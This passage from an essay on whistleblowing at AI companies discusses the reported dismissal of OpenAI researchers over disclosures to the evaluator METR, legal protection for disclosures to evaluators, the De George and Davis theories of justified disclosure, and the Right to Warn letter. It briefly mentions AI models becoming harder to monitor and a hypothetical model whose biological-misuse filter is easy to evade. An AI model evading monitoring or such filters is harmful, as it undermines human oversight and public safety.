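| Wang | She opened one email by accident and reported it. | She used the access after she no longer needed it, or opened messages she knew were private. | She passed on evidence of wrongdoing, which she does not claim to have done. |

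All three describe themselves as employees doing their job. In the letter, they do not claim to have revealed wrongdoing to anyone before OpenAI dismissed them. Congressman Greg Casar therefore went further than the researchers' own account when he said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. He also said he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency.

Whether Korbak was a whistleblower depends on the definition as well as the facts. If he told METR about a failure that OpenAI's managers would have preferred to keep quiet, and his assignment allowed him to, Near and Miceli could count him as a whistleblower because they include people whose job is to report problems. Jubb would not, because he requires the disclosure to be unauthorised. Evidence that Korbak had authorisation would therefore strengthen his defence against OpenAI's accusation but weaken his claim to be a whistleblower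 under Jubb's definition.

Balesni's case depends more on who the recipients were. An agreement between AI companies requires talks with competitors, and an unpublished detail about a model's design is worth more to a competitor than to METR. The same detail might be what the companies needed to discuss, if it explained why a model had become harder to monitor. No public report has shown that he gave such a detail to a competitor. He says he understood senior people at OpenAI to support the work, but they could have supported the project without approving every document.

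The evidence that would decide between these descriptions probably exists:

1. the messages and files that Korbak and Balesni sent, and the names of the recipients
2. the written rules in force on the day they sent them
3. any approval from a manager, board member or executive
4. the logs showing which of the executive's emails Wang opened, and her requests to IT
5. OpenAI's treatment of other employees who had done the same things.

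The fifth item bears most directly on motive. If, for example, twenty employees had sent METR similar messages and OpenAI had dismissed only the one who had been pressing executives about monitorability, a breach of the rules would be a poor explanation for why it chose him. If OpenAI had also dismissed people outside the safety teams for the same breach, its account would be much more convincing.

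OpenAI holds most of this evidence. METR could say whether it received anything it was not supposed to have, though contradicting OpenAI might put its access at risk. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three addressed their letter to, could appoint an investigator to read the messages and publish only the conclusions. That would protect any real secrets and give OpenAI's remaining staff a better idea of what they are allowed to share.

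The letter is mostly public criticism. Its main new facts concern how OpenAI treated the three. Its warning that models are becoming harder to monitor repeats what the company's chief scientist had said in public. Even if the three were not whistleblowers in September, their account of the dismissals could become whistleblowing if evidence shows that OpenAI invented its reasons.

### Should the law protect disclosures to evaluators?

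Charlie Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thought the law "probably shouldn't" protect them. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would withhold judgement until more was known. The three may have a better legal claim over what they told managers and board members, who can be protected recipients, than over anything they told METR.

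There are good reasons for Bullock's view. Anyone can found a safety organisation, and its staff may later work for a competitor. It may also store secrets less securely than a government agency, and unlike a regulator it has no legal duty to follow up a report. Companies might also stop inviting evaluators in if a broad protection gave every employee a legal right to send those evaluators confidential files.

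Turner and colleagues see the dismissals as evidence that voluntary oversight does not work, because OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. On about 29 September, two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which committed companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding".

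That summary assumes that the employees shared the kind of information OpenAI had promised to share. A company can give an evaluator wide access and still forbid employees to send it files without approval. OpenAI also says the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an evaluator.

Turner, Scorah and Koch argue more convincingly that, without a legal duty, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Suppose a company has 100 incident logs, five of which show a serious failure. An evaluator that picks 50 at random has only about a 3% chance of missing all five. If the company picks the 50, it can leave out all five, and the evaluator may then honestly report that it found nothing. An employee who could safely tell the evaluator which logs to ask for would remove much of the company's advantage.

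Bullock's position is compatible with this criticism of self-policing. Lawmakers could require companies to give evaluators access, or protect employees who tell a regulator that a company has misled an evaluator. The regulator would need enough staff who understand the logs, and might be much slower than an evaluator already working inside the company.

A narrower protection would meet most of Bullock's objections. It could cover only disclosures to an evaluator that the company had appointed, and only if the information was relevant to the evaluator's inquiry and the evaluator had agreed to keep it confidential. An employee could then tell METR about a missing log without risking her job, but she would have no right to send that log to a safety group that the company had never dealt with. Such a rule might have protected Korbak, if OpenAI dismissed him for answering METR's questions too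 fully. It would have done little to protect Balesni over talks with other organisations, and it would not have protected Wang.

Companies might still respond by appointing fewer evaluators, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to appoint none. Companies might also define each inquiry so narrowly that almost nothing was relevant to it. The protection would therefore work best alongside a law that requires companies to appoint an evaluator and sets a minimum scope for the inquiry.

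## When disclosure is morally justified

A disclosure can be right even if no law protects it. An engineer who gives a journalist proof of a danger that breaks no law has almost no legal protection in California, but that doesn't settle whether she should do it.

### The presumption against disclosure

The philosophical debate usually starts from the assumption that whistleblowing is wrong unless something justifies it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*. One argument for that assumption goes like this:

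1. When she took the job, the employee freely promised to keep the company's secrets.
2. Her colleagues rely on that promise.
3. Breaking it can harm the company, her colleagues and sometimes the public.
4. It is wrong to break a free promise that others rely on, in a way that can cause harm, without a good enough reason.
5. So it is wrong to disclose the company's secrets without a good enough reason.

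Most AI researchers agree to confidentiality freely, since they can usually find other well-paid work if they don't like the contract. People who signed OpenAI's old exit agreements to keep shares they had already earned were less free to refuse. Even a freely made promise of confidentiality is unusual, because the employee makes it before she knows what the secrets are.

A promise to hide a serious danger is probably not binding. Someone who promises to help with a burglary has no duty to turn up, and an employee can't sign away a stranger's claim to be warned. But an employee who signs a confidentiality agreement makes a more general promise. She agrees to keep a large body of information confidential, and some of it turns out to concern a danger to other people. Either the promise never covered that information, or it did and the danger outweighs the promise.

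Novakovic (2023) takes the second view in *Corporate whistleblowing*. She thinks breaking a promise for good reasons can leave a "moral residue", such as a duty to apologise or make amends. This view also accounts better for uncertainty, because a 60% risk of disaster is a much stronger reason to break a promise than a 3% risk, whereas a promise either covers a fact or doesn't.

The second premise resembles an argument about doctors and lawyers. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits* gives two grounds for professional confidentiality: it builds trust, and it respects clients, who shouldn't have to give up their privacy to get help they need. The second ground hardly applies to an AI company, which isn't a client seeking help. The first does apply, because engineers write more frankly about their mistakes when they don't expect their words to be published. Publishing the record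 of a failed test may also do the most harm to the people who recorded it honestly, since their names are on it.

Colleagues can't reasonably rely on an employee to conceal a danger to outsiders. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Criticism of the company and whistleblowing* tells employees that they have a duty to keep disputes "in-house". That is sensible advice for a quarrel over holidays, but a poor rule when outsiders who don't know about the dispute are in danger.

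The third premise is true, but silence can be harmful as well. Novakovic describes Jeff Morris, who worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia while its financial planners knowingly gave elderly customers harmful advice. He spent five years trying to get the bank and the regulator to act, then went to the press in 2013. His disclosure helped bring about a national inquiry into the industry, but he lost his job because of it, and the financial strain led his family to leave him.

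Novakovic says that silence in such a case may breach the duty not to harm others. This is a slightly odd description of someone who only failed to stop others' bad advice. It fits an employee much better if her own work helps cause the harm. The two best-known theories of justified whistleblowing differ on whether contributing to the harm matters.

### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed his conditions for engineers and other workers in large companies who know that a product is unsafe. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them in De George's own words. An employee may go public if she meets the first three:

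1. The product will do "serious and considerable" harm.
2. She has told her superiors about her concerns.
3. Her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public only if she also meets two more:

4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong.
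5. She has strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

One theory justifies disclosure as a way to prevent harm. Under this theory, if the harm is great enough, the duty to prevent it outweighs an employee's loyalty to the company, but employees don't have to ruin themselves in an attempt that will probably fail.

Whether a disclosure is justified can depend on the exact wording of the conditions. In TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from a course for engineers, the employee has to pursue internal channels only as far as is sensible given the risk to her and others. She also needs only good reason to believe that disclosure will "probably" prevent the harm at reasonable cost. An engineer who finds a danger the night before a launch could meet these conditions but fail the stricter version because she can't reach the board in time.

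### Davis's complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks theories like De George's don't fit what actual whistleblowers do. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he writes of "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". He has three main objections.

The standard theory, as Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes it, rests on a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice. But whistleblowing usually requires a larger sacrifice. It harmed the career prospects of between 43% and 57% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample. After Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator, his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the legal fight that followed. Under the standard theory, hardly any of these people had a duty to speak.

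Davis also points out that there is sometimes no harm for disclosure to prevent. His example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. As Vivian Weil recounts in *Whistleblowing: What Have We Learned Since the Challenger?*, NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather in January 1986, against the engineers' recommendation, and its crew died. People remember Boisjoly as a whistleblower for what he told the presidential commission afterwards, when it was too late to save the crew. Other disclosures concern wrongs that injure nobody. The ethics board of NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, considered a case about defence spending and did not accept the absence of danger to health or safety as sufficient reason to dismiss it.

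His last objection is that whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm they reveal, so a theory that justifies disclosure by the harm it prevents would imply that many admired disclosures were unjustified.

De George's defenders have answers to all three. His theory can praise whistleblowers who sacrifice a great deal to do more than duty requires, a possibility Boot also raises. Boisjoly's testimony could help prevent the next accident. And an attempt that fails can still have been reasonable when it was made. These answers seem adequate, but the first has an awkward result. If people are obliged to disclose only when they would sacrifice little and are likely to succeed, the public can't demand a warning in the cases where companies fight hardest to prevent one.

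Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, sets out his conditions, under which an employee must blow the whistle if:

1. she knows what she would reveal because of her work for the organisation
2. she is a voluntary member of it
3. she believes that it is doing something seriously wrong
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent
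5. she is justified in both beliefs
6. both beliefs are true.

Jing (2024) explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that, on this view, complicity is wrong regardless of its consequences. Disclosure can therefore be a duty even when it changes nothing. This view makes Boisjoly's testimony easier to explain, at least if the commission would otherwise have received a misleading account that drew on his work.

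The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory applies only to current insiders. Strangely, this seems to exclude former employees such as Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson after leaving it.

### A dangerous but lawful release

Suppose an engineer on an AI company's safety team learns that the company will release a new model in three weeks. In internal tests, the model helped people without training in biology plan the production of a dangerous virus. She helped build the filter meant to block such requests, and thinks it is easy to evade. The company disagrees, and will cite her filter as its reason for considering the model safe. She estimates a 3% chance that someone will use the model to start an outbreak, which she thinks would kill about 10,000 people. No law where she works forbids the release.

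Her manager overrules her, and so does the head of safety. The board committee won't meet until after the release.

| Question | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| May she disclose? | Yes, on the softer wording. On the strict one, not until she has tried the board. | His conditions say when she must, which implies that she may. |
| Must she? | Probably not, because she can't show that it would prevent an outbreak. | Yes, if the release is seriously wrong. |
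| Does her work on the filter matter? | No | Yes, because it gives her a part in the release. |
| What if she resigned last month? | The case for disclosure is much the same. | The duty seems to disappear. |

The results are reversed for an accountant at the same company who finds the test report on a printer. De George's theory gives her a duty to reveal it if her evidence would stop the release with little harm to herself. Davis's theory gives her no such duty unless her own work, such as paying the electricity bills, contributes to the wrong. If work like that counts as contributing, every employee is complicit in everything the company does.

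**Uncertain harm.** De George writes of harm that a product "will" do. A faulty car easily meets this condition. If a company sells a million cars and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody, about ten deaths are expected and at least one is almost certain. In the engineer's case, there is a 97% chance that nothing happens. Her figures still imply 300 expected deaths (3% of 10,000), and it would be odd to call that less serious than ten. The condition works better if it covers expected harm, but then whether it is met depends on how accurate her 3% estimate is.

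His fifth condition is harder to repair. Suppose that telling a regulator has a 20% chance of getting the filter fixed, and that the fix would lower the risk of an outbreak from 3% to 1%. Disclosure then reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which saves 40 lives on average. But she has no strong evidence that disclosure will "in fact" prevent an outbreak, because there probably won't be one either way.

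*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the same difficulty in American law. Some statutes require a "substantial and specific" danger, which is hard to prove when experts assess the risks of powerful AI so differently. The paper mentions a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The engineer would pass that test, but so would a colleague with a much weaker case, because almost any warning might reduce the risk slightly. The test therefore also needs to set a minimum reduction in risk.

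Davis's theory avoids some of this, because it allows that the release can be wrong even if no outbreak follows, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver arrives safely. But her managers still disagree with her about whether the risk is 3% and whether taking it is wrong.

De George's fourth condition requires evidence that would convince an impartial observer. The test report would convince such an observer that the model can help with a virus, but it wouldn't show how many criminals would try or how often they would get past the filter. Davis doesn't require the whistleblower to convince anyone, but her beliefs must be true as well as justified, and she can't confirm that they are true before she acts. If the filter turns out to work well, she never had the duty she thought she had. De George's condition is therefore the more useful guide before she acts, and it also protects the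 people she accuses.

**Last resort** Davis's conditions, as Kenyon lists them, don't mention internal channels. De George's do, with good reason, because a manager may know something the employee doesn't. Kenyon objects that reporting inside the company isn't equally safe for everyone. A well-known head of research who tells the board that a release is reckless can expect a hearing, while a junior employee who does the same may only alert the company that it has somebody to silence. Kenyon proposes that the duty to speak should grow with a person's privilege, and complains that neither theory allows for this.

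Greater personal risk seems to weaken the duty to disclose, but it doesn't lower the standard of evidence. An engineer whose right to work in the country depends on her job has a better excuse for silence than the company's co-founder, but she needs just as much proof to accuse someone. She also has a good reason to go to a regulator before the board.

If such a regulator exists, the engineer should probably tell it in confidence. That breaks less of her promise than going to the press, puts fewer people at risk, and gives someone with technical knowledge a chance to find any mistake she has made. De George's conditions are about going public, so they give little guidance on this intermediate step.

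### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was an attempt to create such steps. Its thirteen signatories were current or former employees, eleven of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

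The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is about illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no punishing critics through their vested equity.
2. An anonymous process for raising concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
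3. A culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise such concerns with the same bodies or the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed".

Under the fourth principle, staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, they should stay free to take their concerns to the public, without releasing confidential information unnecessarily. This is close to De George's third condition, except that the company is entitled to hear concerns first only if it has built a channel that works.

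By that standard, OpenAI still hasn't fully earned it, because its 2026 policy doesn't name an independent organisation that staff can take concerns to. However, the signatories didn't explain who decides whether a process is adequate. They also didn't explain whether a process has failed if it carefully considers a concern and rejects it, and the engineer's managers would say that theirs worked.

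### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the letter left far too much to the judgement of individual employees. He accepted that whistleblower protections must exist in some form, but would have limited the letter to discussions of risk that reveal nothing confidential. According to Zvi, Achiam argued that information from a leading AI company can be dangerous whatever the motive for releasing it, and that the threat of release damages the trust that safety staff depend on. He warned that product teams won't invite someone to sensitive meetings if that person might block their launch or publicly attack it later.

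Disclosure could do serious harm if it makes managers afraid to include safety staff in decisions. Suppose that safety staff sit in on 100 launch decisions a year and talk managers out of ten dangerous launches. If fear of disclosure leads managers to invite them to only half as many decisions, five more dangerous launches would go ahead each year. Public disclosures would then have to stop more than five a year to reduce the total.

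Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that product teams had brought her into launch discussions because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though she might delay the launch. This answers half of Achiam's worry well, because it shows that colleagues will tolerate objections during such discussions. It doesn't show that they would include someone who might later publish what she heard.

Others have tried to reduce the danger by limiting who receives the information. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 study of expert opinion, includes a suggestion for safe reporting channels that minimise information hazards (harm that true information can do in the wrong hands). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a clear reporting process can support accountability while guarding against misuse of the reported information. If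 the engineer tells only one cleared official about the virus tests, a terrorist is unlikely to learn of them.

The engineer can also remove technical detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, suggests letting employees disclose "only a very small amount of information" to the inspecting side. She might give an inspector only the name of a test to ask about, which would be useless to a competitor. This is the safest kind of disclosure but the least useful to the public, because a newspaper would need more detail.

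Even a warning without technical detail carries some risk, because a criminal who hears "this model can help people make a virus" learns which model to try. A warning before the release is safer than one after it, since the company can still fix the filter. The risk is easy to exaggerate, because AI companies themselves publish results on biological weapons when they release models.

These replies answer Achiam's first point fairly well while a confidential recipient is available and willing to act. They don't help once every such recipient has failed, the situation the fourth principle describes. Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, defended the principle as an incentive, since companies may not build a good internal process unless they suffer for lacking one. Zvi accepted the need for some fallback but thought the fourth principle went too far. He suggested distinguishing between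 forms of retaliation. He thought a company might be entitled to dismiss an employee who publishes its secrets, but that it was reasonable to ask it not to sue or blacklist her for warning the public.

This compromise is attractive because people who disclose still lose something but aren't ruined. The prospect of loss discourages people who don't much believe their own warnings. Unfortunately, it also discourages people who can't afford to lose a salary, and their warnings are no more likely to be wrong than anyone else's.

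### What a critic owes

An engineer who calls her company reckless but reveals no secrets doesn't have to meet De George's conditions. She has broken no promise, so she doesn't have to wait for the board to reject her concerns before she speaks publicly. She still has duties to her readers and to the people she criticises.

A critic should be accurate, which for an opinion mostly means showing what it is based on. Kumar and Santoro require disclosures to be informative, truthful and supported by evidence, and a critic can follow the same rules. "I saw this", "a colleague told me" and "I infer this from published reports" are different claims, and readers can't tell which one a critic is making unless she says so. When Jacob Coxon said in New York that people no longer check AI-written code carefully, he could have added which company he meant and whether he had seen it himself, though naming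 the company might have revealed something confidential.

It is hard for a critic to be fair to colleagues when she describes them as a group. Coxon wrote that many executives sound calm in the press and frightened in private. If her description could refer to any of thirty people but only ten behave that way, the other twenty come under suspicion and can't clear themselves. Naming the ten would betray private conversations. It would be fairer to ask them to speak for themselves, as Evan Hubinger did without being asked. Novakovic cites the philosopher Matthew Pianalto, who holds that moral courage includes treating opponents as people who can give reasons and change their minds. For a critic, that means reporting the best reason her managers gave her along with her objection to it.

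A whistleblower should also disclose her interests, including shares, a new employer, and anyone who helps with publicity. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead METR, went further and sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. Disclosure is usually enough, and it is a smaller sacrifice. Coxon's readers could weigh his criticism of OpenAI properly because he said he still owned part of the company.

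A critic shouldn't hint at secrets that nobody can check. If she says "If you had seen what I've seen, you wouldn't sleep," she is trying to frighten readers with evidence they can't judge. If the hint is true, it may also reveal something she promised to keep quiet. She can avoid both problems by saying only what she would say no matter what the secret was. For example, she can say "I can't discuss test results" if she would also say it about good results.

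If her argument rests entirely on public facts, she can say so, which would meet part of Casey Newton's complaint about vague warnings.

### Can resigning and criticising be enough?

Kokotajlo acted roughly as a conscientious critic might. According to a New York Times report that Zvi quotes, he told Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", and felt that little changed although Altman claimed to agree. He then resigned, risked his equity and criticised the company without revealing secrets about its technology. His main worry was OpenAI's general direction, which he could explain to the public without confidential documents.

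If the engineer with the virus tests did the same, she would leave out the most important fact. Suppose a regulator has time to examine one of twenty planned releases. If she says only that the industry is reckless, the regulator has no reason to pick her company's model and only a 5% chance of choosing it at random. If she names the model and the test in confidence, the regulator can examine that model first. On De George's theory, her public criticism would be a poor substitute for disclosure because it would do little to prevent the harm.

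It would be strange if resigning ended her duty to warn people, although Davis's theory might seem to imply this because she would no longer be a member of the organisation. Her filter would still be in the model, the company would still cite it, and people would be in the same danger. A better version of the theory would hold that the duty arises when she learns what her work is for and continues after she leaves.

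Barnes thought confidentiality agreements were among the biggest obstacles to criticism of AI companies on safety, but they matter much less to a former employee who knows no decisive confidential facts. Such a person can fulfil their duty to speak out by criticising the company publicly. Coxon may be an example, since he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

If she does have decisive facts, public criticism can fulfill her duty to warn as long as she has also given those facts in confidence to someone who can act on them. For example, she might publish her general view and give the test results to a regulator. If no such person exists, or the regulator ignores her, her criticism doesn't fulfill the duty. She may still have a good excuse, because a person with two children and a mortgage doesn't have to risk bankruptcy for a 20% chance of getting a filter fixed. But even then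 she hasn't given the warning, and she shouldn't let her readers think they have heard the worst of what she knows.
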